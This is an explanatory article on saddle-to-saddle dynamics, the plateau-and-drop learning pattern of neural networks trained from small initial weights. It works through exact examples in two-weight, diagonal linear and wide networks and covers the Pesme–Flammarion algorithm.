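# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics: the intermediate solutions that small-initialization networks visit

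## Gradient descent from a small start

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern that occurs when a neural network trains from weights that are all close to zero. The network's error stays almost flat for a long time, drops quickly, then flattens out at a lower level, and this may repeat several times. On each flat stretch the network computes a simple approximation to its task, slightly more complex than the previous one. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces the pattern through linear networks, nonlinear networks and self-attention models (self-attention is the core operation of transformers, the networks behind current language models). Most of the exact results concern much smaller models, and the smallest useful one has two weights.

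### Weights, losses and saddles

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over a set of examples. The loss surface is like a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss, except that it has as many horizontal directions as the network has weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly computing the slope at the current location (the gradient) and taking a small step downhill. The learning rate controls the size of the step.

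Theorists usually replace the steps of gradient descent with smooth motion, called gradient flow, in which the weights θ obey dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ for a loss L. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) treats gradient flow as an approximation, for small enough steps, to both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Time in gradient flow is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so t = 7 at a learning rate of 0.01 is about 700 steps.

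The motion stops wherever the gradient is zero. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) sorts these critical points into local minima, local maxima and saddles. Every neighbourhood of a saddle contains points with higher loss and points with lower loss, as at the top of a mountain pass. Under gradient flow, a network exactly on a saddle stays there. A network close to one usually escapes, but slowly, because the loss surface nearby is almost flat. This slow stretch, in which the loss hardly falls, is called a plateau. Fukumizu and Amari warn that people easily mistake a plateau for a local minimum, and the two look alike on a loss curve until the loss drops.

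How long the escape takes depends on how close to the saddle the weights start, and so on the initialization scale α, the typical size of the weights before training. Practitioners usually draw the starting weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, and α is then its standard deviation.

### Two weights and one slope

Take the model f(x) = uvx. It multiplies one input x by a weight v and then by a weight u. The data lie on the line y = sx with s > 0, and the inputs have a mean square of 1, so that half the mean squared error is

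L = ½(s − uv)².

A single weight could fit this line just as well. The extra weight adds nothing to what the model can compute, but it changes how gradient flow gets there:

du/dt = v(s − uv),  dv/dt = u(s − uv).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so neither moves at u = v = 0, where the loss is ½s². Increasing both weights by a small ε lowers the loss to ½(s − ε²)², while increasing one and decreasing the other by ε raises it to ½(s + ε²)², so the origin is a saddle. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = s.

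Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations as part of a theory of larger linear networks. Near the origin uv is negligible, so the sum u + v grows like e^(st) while the difference u − v shrinks like e^(−st). The two weights therefore become nearly equal early on, almost regardless of where they began. (The exception is a start with u = −v exactly, from which gradient flow slides into the saddle and never leaves.) Saxe and colleagues accordingly set u = v, as a reasonable limit for small random starts. Now write a = uv for the slope that the model currently computes. The product rule gives

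da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. The factor s − a is the amount still to learn, and the factor 2a grows with what the model has already learned. At a small start there is everything to learn and almost nothing to learn it with. Separating the variables and integrating yields

ln(a/(s − a)) = ln(a₀/(s − a₀)) + 2st,

where a₀ is the starting value of a, and solving for a gives an S-shaped curve:

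a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀).

At half-learning a equals s/2, which makes the left side of the integrated equation zero. The time to get there is

t = (1/(2s)) · ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, a₀ is 10⁻⁶ and a reaches s/2 at t ≈ 6.9. The loss starts at 0.5 and is still 0.4996 at t = 3. By t = 5 it has fallen to 0.479, a decline few people would notice on a plot. It is 0.125 at t = 6.9 and about 0.0001 at t = 9. Other initial weights change this delay as follows.

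| Starting weights (u = v) | Starting product a₀ | Time to half-learning | Time from 10% to 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻² | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 20.7 | 2.2 |

Shrinking the weights a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶, only doubles the wait, and shrinking them another thousandfold adds the same 6.9. For small α the wait is close to ln(1/α)/s, because a₀ = α² and the logarithm turns the square into a factor of 2 that cancels the 2 in the formula. (Some papers use α for the product a₀ instead of the weights, so their constants differ by that factor.) The last column does not change, because once learning gets going it takes the same time from any of these starts. The drop looks more abrupt from a tiny start only because the flat stretch before it is longer.

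Starting from unequal weights, u = 0.001 and v = 0, delays half-learning only slightly, from 6.9 to about 7.6. The strength s matters more. With both weights starting at 0.001, half-learning takes 3.6 for a target slope of 2 and 13.1 for a target slope of ½. A larger linear network with several such strengths learns them one at a time, strongest first, which produces a staircase of plateaus. The two-weight model has only one saddle, so it has only one step.

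### A large start

The plateau exists because u² + v², the factor in front of s − a, is tiny at first. Suppose instead that u = 10 and v = 0, with s = 1. The model again outputs zero, and its loss is again 0.5, just as at the saddle. What follows is quite different. Under gradient flow u² and v² change at the same rate, so the difference λ = u² − v² never changes, and since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v²,

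da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) · (s − a).

For λ = 0 this is the logistic equation again. For λ = 100 the square root only goes from 100 to 100.02 during training, so it is practically constant and a approaches 1 exponentially from the start. It reaches 1/2 at t ≈ 0.007, about a thousandth of the time needed when both weights start at 0.001. The advantage is smaller when measured in steps, because the steeper surface requires a learning rate below about 0.02, while any rate below 1 works from the small start. Training ends with u = 10.0005 and v = 0.1, whereas both weights grow a thousandfold from the small start.

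Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training. The weights barely move, the loss falls smoothly, and the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting point. For very wide networks, the tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) treats lazy training and this linearization as the same condition. Researchers call the opposite case rich, or feature learning. Large weights alone do not make training lazy. Chizat and colleagues also require the initial output to stay bounded. In the two-weight model, for example, starting from u = v = 10 gives an initial slope of 100, so both weights have to fall to 1.

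The balance between layers therefore matters as well as their overall scale. In *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), Dominé, Anguita and colleagues solved the matrix version of the problem and followed the dynamics from one regime to the other as they varied λ, which measures the difference in scale between the two layers. Experiments in *Get rich quick* (2024) showed that a network with a small overall scale can end up in either regime, depending on the relative scale of its layers.

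Width also shifts the line, because in a two-layer network with many hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output), the factor in front of s − a becomes a sum over all the units. A wide network can therefore train lazily even when each weight is small. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, made this precise for networks that only multiply matrices. They drew the weights with variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers, and let w grow. For γ below 1, the starting point lies very near a global minimum and far from every saddle. For γ above 1, it lies near a saddle and far from every global minimum. At a width of 1,000, the border between these cases corresponds to a typical weight of roughly 0.03. In their simulations of four-layer networks, as width grew, the plateaus vanished for γ below 1, lengthened for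 γ above 1, and stayed roughly the same length at γ = 1.

Training from large starting weights often reduces the training loss quickly and smoothly, but the resulting network can do worse on new data. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data generated by a three-neuron network in 100 dimensions. Its test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it matched that of the linear approximation. Convolutional image networks also did worse in the lazy regime. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 (every row a multiple of one row) from a fifth of its entries. Lazy networks did about as badly as guessing zero for every entry, or worse, whereas test error approached zero for small starts. The three-neuron and matrix tasks both have a simple hidden structure, which suits a small start, so these results are weaker evidence about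 tasks without such structure.

Zhang and colleagues found a gradual transition between the extremes. As they raised the scale of the random starting weights, the plateaus shortened, and at intermediate scales the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. They also found that training can follow a smooth exponential curve without being lazy. Linear networks that start with large weights of just the right low rank show such a curve but still end at the low-rank solution typical of rich learning.

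### Where the idea came from

Plateaus were a known problem in the 1990s, when theorists often studied a student network that learns to copy a fixed teacher network from a stream of examples. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla derived exact equations for this setting in the limit of many inputs and worked through a student and a teacher with three hidden units each. The student soon reached an unstable state in which each of its units was an equal blend of the teacher's three. After a long plateau, the tiny differences left over from the random start grew until each student unit matched one teacher unit and the error fell towards zero. The overlaps between different units started at 10⁻¹² or less, but the weights did not start especially close to zero, so the plateau came more from the symmetry between units than from small weights.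 Its length depended on how asymmetric the start was, and for small learning rates it was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the steps follow a gradient flow.

Fukumizu and Amari gave a geometric explanation for such plateaus. They proved that a critical point of a network with H − 1 hidden units gives rise to lines of critical points in a network with H units; some of these points are saddles. Saxe and colleagues later derived the exact solutions described above. Their S-shaped curve came reasonably close to simulations of linear networks with small random weights. On one task it also came reasonably close to a network with a tanh nonlinearity, though they expected the nonlinear match to depend on the problem.

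The name "saddle-to-saddle" comes from a 2021 paper by Jacot and colleagues. They conjectured that as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow in a deep linear network passes close to a series of saddles, each with matrices of higher rank than the last, until it reaches a minimum. They proved this for the path from the origin to the next saddle and supported the rest with simulations, including one in which a four-layer network fitting a rank-3 matrix paused on three plateaus. Research on teacher-student models also continues. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies a student whose teacher has a very large number of features, and this student also learns different parts of the teacher's function in sequence.

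Two questions have persisted since then. The first is what determines how long a network stays near each saddle. With two weights, the time depends on the strength s and the logarithm of the initialization scale, but later saddles, deeper networks and nonlinear networks need not follow the same rule. The second is when a network loses a capability by leaving a saddle. The two-weight model only stops outputting zero, but another network might perform well on some test while it is near an intermediate saddle and badly after it leaves. It is much less obvious when that should happen.

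## What a visited solution is

A visited solution is the input-output function that a network computes while its weights stay near a saddle. The two-weight model has one, the function that outputs zero for every input. More precisely, for a fixed architecture and dataset, a function is a visited solution if, as the initialization scale α shrinks, gradient flow passes ever closer to a saddle that computes it and the time spent there grows without limit. This can happen only near a critical point, because elsewhere the gradient is nonzero and the weights move on in a time that stays bounded however small α is.

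A visited solution differs from three things that can look similar on a loss curve. At a local minimum the gradient is also zero, but no small change of the weights lowers the loss, so training that settles there never leaves. The final solution is the function at which training ends, usually a global minimum. Training can also slow down where the loss surface slopes gently and has no critical point. A smaller initialization scale α lengthens a visit to a saddle but has little effect on the time training takes to cross a gentle slope.

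Knowing the function a network computes is not enough to tell whether it is visiting a solution. The two-weight model outputs zero at the saddle u = v = 0, but it also outputs zero at the large initialization u = 10, v = 0, where the gradient has size 10 and training immediately moves the weights away.

### Partial fits in linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is a product β_i = u_i·v_i, the saddles have a simple description. Write L for the squared error and g_i for its slope with respect to β_i. The chain rule gives

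∂L/∂u_i = v_i·g_i,  ∂L/∂v_i = u_i·g_i.

The derivatives of the loss with respect to u_i and v_i are both zero only if g_i, the slope of the loss in β_i, is zero or u_i = v_i = 0. At a critical point, each coefficient is therefore either absent (u_i = v_i = 0) or has zero slope. Because the squared error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of β, the coefficients that are present form the least-squares fit that uses only their inputs. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this, and also that every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. The loss can be lowered from such a saddle in the same way as from the origin of the two-weight model. If the fit is not globally optimal, some absent coefficient has g_i ≠ 0, and giving its u_i and v_i a small size ε, with signs that make β_i opposite in sign to g_i, lowers the loss by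 about |g_i|ε².

Their two-input example shows how different these partial fits can be from the final one. The best coefficients solve

β₁ + 0.2β₂ = 0.2,  0.2β₁ + 0.1β₂ = 0.16,

which gives β = (−0.2, 2). Without the second input, the first equation alone gives (0.2, 0). Without the first input, the second gives (0, 1.6). These two points and (0, 0) are the saddles, with losses of 0.06, 0.006 and 0.07, and gradient flow from a small start visits all three. The first coefficient is 0.2 in one visited solution and −0.2 at the end, because the two inputs are correlated and the first partly stands in for the second when it is used alone. A visited solution is therefore not always a piece of the final one.

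For fully connected linear networks, the pieces are modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with variance 1), the target map is a sum of modes, and at every critical point a two-layer network computes this sum with some modes missing and the rest at full strength. Zhang and colleagues trace this result to a 1989 paper by Baldi and Hornik and give the version for correlated inputs, in which the network keeps some output directions of the least-squares map and drops the others.

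For a target with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the loss at a critical point is half the sum of the squares of the missing strengths, plus any error that no linear map could remove. Leaving that error aside, the loss is 7 with no modes, 2.5 with only the strongest and 0.5 with the two strongest. The three modes can be combined in eight ways, and every combination except the full set is a saddle. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) classifies all the critical points of deep linear networks under squared loss and shows that each is either a global minimum or a saddle, so depth adds no bad local minima.

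A given run never visits most of these saddles. For example, the mode of strength 2 alone is a saddle with a loss of 5, but from a small random start the network generally visits the saddle with only the strongest mode first. For general data, Zhang and colleagues call it an open problem which saddle of a given rank the network approaches.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Nonlinear networks have no modes to leave out, but they do have units, and the saddles of a wide network include the critical points of narrower ones. For two-layer networks this is Fukumizu and Amari's result, and a small example shows why it holds. The simplest case is a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = v·tanh(ux), at a critical point. Write r for the error, the desired output minus f(x), on each training example. The two gradients are zero when the averages of

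r·tanh(ux) and v·r·x·tanh′(ux)

over the training set are both zero. Now build a network with two neurons. Give both the incoming weight u, and split the outgoing weight into λv and (1 − λ)v. The output is λv·tanh(ux) + (1 − λ)v·tanh(ux) = v·tanh(ux), so the errors r have not changed. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the first average again, which is zero. The gradients for the incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the second, also zero. This works for every λ, which is why Fukumizu and Amari found whole lines of critical points.

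*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extended this construction to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) covered neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads with a single theorem. By this theorem, a fixed point of gradient flow (their term for a critical point) in a network with H − 1 units corresponds to a fixed point in the network with H units that computes the same function. They give four ways to add the extra unit, depending on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights.

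| What the unit must satisfy | The extra unit | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any unit will do | Copies another unit's incoming weights and takes a share of its outgoing weight | Two units with equal weights stay equal |
| Some setting of the incoming weights gives zero output | Uses that setting, with an outgoing weight of zero | A silent unit stays silent |
| Output scales with the incoming weights, as for ReLU (which outputs its input if positive, else zero) | Copies another unit's incoming weights times a constant, and takes a share of its outgoing weight | Two units with proportional weights stay proportional |
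| Output is linear in the incoming weights | Takes combinations of the other units' weights, while their outgoing weights compensate | A unit whose weights combine those of other units keeps doing so |

Fukumizu and Amari had already found the constructions in the first two rows. The two that Zhang and colleagues added matter for training because the saddles their networks visited came from the last three rows, never from plain duplication.

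Repeating the step shows that even the best solution of a one-unit network is a fixed point of a network with a thousand units, though not necessarily a saddle. Zhang and colleagues cite Fukumizu and Amari, and the later *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019), for the claim that these embedded points are saddles under mild conditions. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes an exception. If small changes to a neuron's incoming weights do not alter its output on any training example, as with a ReLU neuron that is off for every example, splitting that neuron at a local minimum of the narrow network produces only local minima in the wide one. A network that reached such a minimum would stay there, so its function would be a final solution.

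### Why few units means simple

The right-hand column of the table describes invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight configurations that gradient flow never leaves. For example, two units with equal weights have equal gradients, so their weights stay equal. A network on such a manifold can compute only what a narrower network can, because removing one of the two units and doubling the other's outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The effective width is the smallest number of units that could compute the same function, and each independent relation of this kind lowers it by one.

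These manifolds connect the saddles. If a small change to the weights at a saddle of effective width h breaks exactly one relation, the network moves onto a manifold of effective width h + 1. Gradient flow then keeps the network on that manifold and lowers the loss as it approaches a fixed point, which may be another saddle of the full network. This path is one saddle-to-saddle step.

"Simple" here therefore means that few units are enough to express the function. For Zhang and colleagues, this means low rank for a linear network, few kinks for a ReLU network, and few kernels or heads for convolutional and attention models. The measure depends on the architecture. For example, f(x) = x takes one linear unit but two ReLU units, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A simple function may still do poorly on new data. Zhang and colleagues mention image classifiers that rely on texture when shape would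 generalize better.

A real trajectory starts near a manifold, not exactly on it, and the small deviations grow during training. No one yet knows how close to the manifold the weights must be to reach the next saddle before they drift away. Theorists have proved the whole sequence of visits only for diagonal linear networks. The manifolds show that a path between saddles exists, but whether gradient descent follows it depends on the architecture and the data.

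### Strict and degenerate saddles

The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure the curvature of the loss surface in different directions. A saddle is strict if at least one eigenvalue is negative, so that the surface curves downwards in some direction. The origin of the two-weight model is a strict saddle, with eigenvalues s and −s. The saddles of diagonal networks with two weights per coefficient are also strict, and each absent coefficient contributes a pair of eigenvalues ±g_i. In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and a spare hidden unit, the most negative eigenvalue is minus the strength of the strongest missing mode. For example, if the modes have strengths 3, 2 and 1, it is −2 at the saddle where the network has learned only the strongest mode.

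A third weight changes this. For f(x) = uvwx the loss is

½(s − uvw)² = ½s² − s·uvw + ½(uvw)².

Near the origin, the lowest-order varying term in the loss is a product of three small weights, so every second derivative is zero at the origin. The loss still falls if all three weights grow together, but this decrease is third-order and doesn't show up in the curvature. The origin is therefore a degenerate, or non-strict, saddle, as it is for any linear network with three or more layers. Small deviations from a strict saddle grow exponentially at a rate set by the curvature, but near the degenerate origin the growth rate is smaller when the weights are smaller, so the network leaves far more slowly.

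Strict and non-strict saddles can compute the same function. In the three-weight model, every point (0, 0, w) is critical and computes the zero function. The curvature there is ±s|w| in two directions, so the saddle is strict when w ≠ 0 and non-strict when w = 0. In deep networks, strictness therefore depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. Achour and colleagues give a general test for strictness in deep linear networks, based on the ranks of products of some of the weight matrices, and identify large sets of both kinds of saddle.

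### Passing at a distance

No real run starts at α = 0, so no trajectory reaches an intermediate saddle exactly. We can calculate how close a trajectory gets for a diagonal network with two uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1 and target slopes 2 and 1. Each slope follows the logistic equation of the two-weight model, and the intermediate saddle is at (2, 0). The table gives the second slope when the first reaches 1.98, with all weights starting at α.

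| α | Second slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000014 |

At α = 10⁻⁶ the network effectively reaches the saddle. At α = 0.1 it still learns the larger slope first, but it has learned more than half of the second slope before it finishes the first, so "visit" is no longer a useful word. There is no natural cut-off between these cases. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, larger random starts also kept the trajectory further from the saddles. If the two slopes were equal, the network would learn them together and skip the intermediate saddle at any α.

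Networks can also visit intermediate solutions when they start from large weights. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, a starting point close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and plateaus appeared later.

### Small gradients that are not saddles

A small gradient is weak evidence of a nearby saddle. With s = 1 and both weights at 0.001, the two-weight model is very close to its saddle, and its gradient has norm about 0.0014. A linear loss with slope 0.001 has a smaller gradient but no critical point.

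Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that this confusion affects research methods too. Algorithms that search for critical points often end up in, or pass through, regions where the size of the gradient is stationary but not zero. In these regions the Hessian times the gradient is close to zero, so the loss is approximately linear along the gradient. Frye and colleagues therefore warn that earlier studies claiming to have found critical points of neural network losses need careful reading.

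The Hessian helps to tell the cases apart. Newton's method uses the gradient and the Hessian to estimate where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight example, one step of the method lands about 0.0014 from the saddle. On the straight slope, the curvature is zero, so the step is undefined.

### Learning in sequence without saddles

Features can also appear one after another for reasons unrelated to saddles. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent that first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied it on two-layer diagonal networks with a classification loss and a single training example, whose coordinates μ_j serve as features of different strengths. With all weights starting at the same value, coefficient β_j grows at the rate

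2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n),

times a factor common to all coefficients, where n increases with the size of the weights. Under ordinary gradient flow ρ is 0, and the strongest feature always grows fastest. Under SAM the bracket penalizes strong features while n is small.

In their example with μ = (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), ρ = 1 and starting weights of 0.4, n begins at about 7.8. The weakest feature therefore grows at a rate of 3.9, while the strongest shrinks at a rate of 0.4. As the weights grow, the penalty fades, and each feature in turn has the largest coefficient, from the weakest to the strongest. The training loss plateaus early and then drops quickly, much as it would after a saddle visit.

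Yet this loss has no intermediate saddles. Its slope with respect to u_j is μ_j·v_j times a factor that is never zero, and the same holds with u and v exchanged, so the only critical point is the origin. All the coefficients are present from the start, and the order comes from the penalty. Moon and colleagues write that saddle points "play no constructive role" in the mechanism, except that a very small initialization can prevent SAM from escaping the origin. Their result covers a simplified model, though the pattern persisted in their experiments with several examples and with deeper diagonal networks. Still, it shows that a plateau followed by a new feature does not establish saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

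### Recognizing a visit

Four measurements together make a good case that a plateau is a visit to a saddle.

| Measurement | Visit to a saddle | Local minimum | Gentle slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | Dips, then rises as the loss drops; the dip deepens as α shrinks | Falls to zero and stays there | Small and roughly steady |
| Lowest Hessian eigenvalue | Clearly negative, unless the saddle is degenerate | Zero or positive | Can have either sign |
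| Comparison with a narrower network | Outputs match one of its critical points, often its best fit | Outputs may also match | No particular reason to match |
| Length of the plateau as α shrinks | Grows | Training never leaves | Changes little |

Comparing a network with a narrower one of the same architecture identifies which solution it is visiting. The narrower network is trained to convergence from several starts, and its outputs are compared with those of the large network during the plateau, preferably on new inputs rather than training examples. Equal losses are not enough, since two different functions can have the same loss. A large network at a saddle may not match the narrow network's best fit, because some saddles correspond to worse critical points of the narrow network, like the one that keeps only the mode of strength 2. A match without a dip in the gradient does not prove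 a visit, as the start at u = 10, v = 0 shows.

Effective width can also be read from the weights, but the method depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The largest singular value of the first-layer weight matrix grew during the first drop in the loss and the second largest during the second drop, while the third stayed close to zero, which is consistent with one new effective unit per drop. The same measurement would be misleading in a tanh network, where rank-one weights do not generally make the network equivalent to a single neuron. In networks whose extra units are silent, effective width is the number of units with sizeable weights.

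Zhang and colleagues know of no fixed points other than the ones they construct, but they leave open whether others exist, including ones that arise only for particular datasets. If there were no others, a network on a plateau near a saddle would always be computing something a narrower network could compute. Without a proof of this, one has to check at each plateau whether a narrower network could compute the same function.

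## Diagonal linear networks: one coordinate at a time

In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient is a product, β_i = u_i·v_i. Theorists can compute from the data every intermediate solution that training visits and how long it stays near each one. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the product form also affects which of them gradient flow reaches.

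### From weights to coefficients

Let g_i again be the slope of the loss with respect to β_i. The weights obey du_i/dt = −v_i·g_i and dv_i/dt = −u_i·g_i, and adding and subtracting these equations separates them:

d(u_i + v_i)/dt = −g_i·(u_i + v_i),  d(u_i − v_i)/dt = g_i·(u_i − v_i).

Suppose that every u_i starts at √2·α and every v_i at 0, the start that Pesme and Flammarion analyse. Write G_i for the accumulated pull on coefficient i, which is the integral of −g_i over training time so far. The sum of the two weights is then √2·α·e^(G_i) and their difference is √2·α·e^(−G_i). Since β_i is a quarter of the difference between the squares of these two quantities,

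β_i = α²·sinh(2G_i).

Each coefficient therefore depends on its past only through one number, the accumulated pull. Solving for G_i and differentiating gives

d/dt [½·arcsinh(β_i/α²)] = −g_i.

This is a mirror flow. In ordinary gradient flow the slope moves the coefficients themselves, while in a mirror flow it moves a transformed version of them, the gradient ∇φ(β) of some convex function φ called the potential. The potential here is the hyperbolic entropy,

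φ_α(β) = ½ Σ_i [β_i·arcsinh(β_i/α²) − √(β_i² + α⁴) + α²].

The potential helps because the loss is convex in β, although it is not convex in the weights. When α is large, φ_α is close to β²/(4α²) in each coordinate, and the mirror flow is just a fast version of ordinary gradient flow, as in lazy training. When α is small, arcsinh(x) is close to ln(2x) for the relevant x, which gives

φ_α(β) ≈ ln(1/α)·Σ|β_i| + ½ Σ|β_i|·(ln(2|β_i|) − 1).

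The first term grows as α shrinks and the second does not, so the potential divided by ln(1/α) approaches the ℓ1 norm, Σ|β_i|, which statisticians use as a penalty to obtain solutions with few nonzero coefficients. The ratio converges slowly. For a single coefficient of 1, it is 0.967 at α = 0.01 and 0.989 at α = 10⁻⁶.

### The threshold at ±1

Rescaled time τ is training time divided by ln(1/α). Measure the pull in the same unit, so that q_i = G_i/ln(1/α). Once the accumulated pull is large, the formula for β_i becomes

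|β_i| ≈ ½·α^(2 − 2|q_i|),

and q_i behaves like a switch. At α = 10⁻⁶, a coefficient with q_i = 0.5 has size 5 × 10⁻⁷. It has size 0.03 at q_i = 0.9, 0.5 at q_i = 1 and about 8 at q_i = 1.1. At α = 10⁻²⁰ the values at 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.00005 and 5,000. In the limit, a coefficient is zero as long as |q_i| is below 1, and |q_i| can never exceed 1 because the coefficient would become infinite. Before that happens, the growing coefficient changes the predictions until its own slope is zero, and q_i stops at 1 or −1.

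Pesme and Flammarion express all of this in one condition on the limiting path:

−∫₀^τ ∇L(β(σ)) dσ ∈ ∂‖β(τ)‖₁.

The left side is the vector q. The right side is the subdifferential of the ℓ1 norm at β, the set of its possible slopes there: 1 for a positive coefficient, −1 for a negative one, and anything from −1 to 1 for zero. They show that this condition alone determines the number of jumps, their times, and the solutions between them.

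### The algorithm, step by step

Between jumps the limiting path stays still, so the slopes are constant and q moves in straight lines. A short procedure that starts at β = 0 and q = 0 therefore gives the path.

1. Compute −∇L at the current solution. Each q_i changes at this rate.
2. Find the first moment at which a moving q_i reaches 1 or −1. The time until then is the dwell time at the current solution.
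3. Refit the coefficients by minimizing the loss under sign constraints. A coefficient with q_i = 1 must be zero or positive, one with q_i = −1 must be zero or negative, and all others must be zero.
4. Stop if the gradient is zero. Otherwise return to step 1.

The two-input problem whose saddles appeared earlier has best coefficients β* = (−0.2, 2) and loss L = ½(β − β*)ᵀM(β − β*), where M = ((1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1)). At the origin, −∇L = Mβ* = (0.2, 0.16).

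| Rescaled time | Visited solution | −∇L there | q at the start and end of the stay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.16) | (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.12) | (1, 0.8) to (1, 1) | 0.12 |
| 6.67 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | (−0.12, 0) | (1, 1) to (−1, 1) | 0.012 |
| from 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) throughout | 0 |

The first coordinate reaches its threshold after 1/0.2 = 5 units. The best fit that uses it alone is 0.2, so the network jumps to (0.2, 0), where the slope in β₁ is zero and q₁ stays at 1. At that point q₂ is 0.2 short of its threshold and approaches it at a rate of 0.12, so it takes another 1.67 units to get there.

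At this point both coordinates can be nonzero, and the best fit using both is (−0.2, 2). The network cannot jump there yet, because a negative β₁ requires q₁ = −1, and q₁ is at 1 and cannot change instantly. The refit must therefore keep both coefficients at zero or above. The best such fit is (0, 1.6), which switches the first coordinate off. The pull on that coordinate is now −0.12, so q₁ takes 2/0.12 = 16.7 units of time to go from 1 to −1. Only then can β₁ become negative and the network reach (−0.2, 2).

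(These losses are twice those given earlier for the same points, because M here is a sum over the two examples instead of an average. Averaging would double the stays and leave the path unchanged.)

Pesme and Flammarion prove that for general data the loss falls at every jump and the procedure ends at the minimizer of the loss with the smallest ℓ1 norm. It takes at most 2^d steps for d inputs. The example uses all four possible sets of active coordinates.

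After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that the algorithm already existed. Burger, Möller, Benning and Osher had published it in 2013 as the adaptive inverse scale space method, for compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from few measurements. They came to it through Bregman iteration, a technique for ℓ1 problems, rather than through neural networks. Pesme and Flammarion found no earlier proof that each refit has a unique answer and no earlier bound on the number of steps.

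### Coordinates that switch off

The algorithm gives the order of events, but the flow itself shows why the first coordinate disappears. While both coefficients are positive and well above α² in size, they obey approximately

dβ₁/dt = 2β₁·(0.2 − β₁ − 0.2β₂),  dβ₂/dt = 2β₂·(0.16 − 0.2β₁ − 0.1β₂).

These equations have the Lotka–Volterra form, which biologists use to model competing species. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, noted the same correspondence for a version of the network with a single weight per coefficient. In the example, the second coefficient acts like a species invading a population that consists only of the first. Once β₂ exceeds 1, the growth rate of β₁ is negative however small β₁ has become. Since β₂ continues toward 1.6, β₁ keeps shrinking for half of the long third stay, passes through zero when q₁ does, and then becomes increasingly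 negative.

The jump that removes the first coordinate also cuts the training loss by 90%, so whether the removal counts as a lost capability depends on the test used.

Stranger sequences are possible. Pesme and Flammarion ran a three-input problem with

M = ((20, 6, −1.4), (6, 2, −0.4), (−1.4, −0.4, 0.12)) and β* = (1, 9, 10).

The algorithm gives the path (0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0), (1, 9, 10), with losses of 101, 11, 1 and 0. The first coordinate again switches on and off, then returns with its original sign just as the third coordinate activates. Two coordinates can therefore activate at once, and the number of active coordinates can stay the same while the loss falls by a factor of 11.

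Such reversals also do not require a specially chosen matrix. One of their experiments used five examples with seven independent, normally distributed inputs, only two of which affected the output. At least one coordinate switched off during training. In another experiment, with six examples and six inputs, several coordinates switched off together.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that, as α goes to 0, the coefficients in rescaled time converge to the path that the algorithm produces. The convergence is uniform on any closed time interval that contains no jumps. It cannot be uniform across a jump, because the trajectories for α > 0 are continuous and the limit is not.

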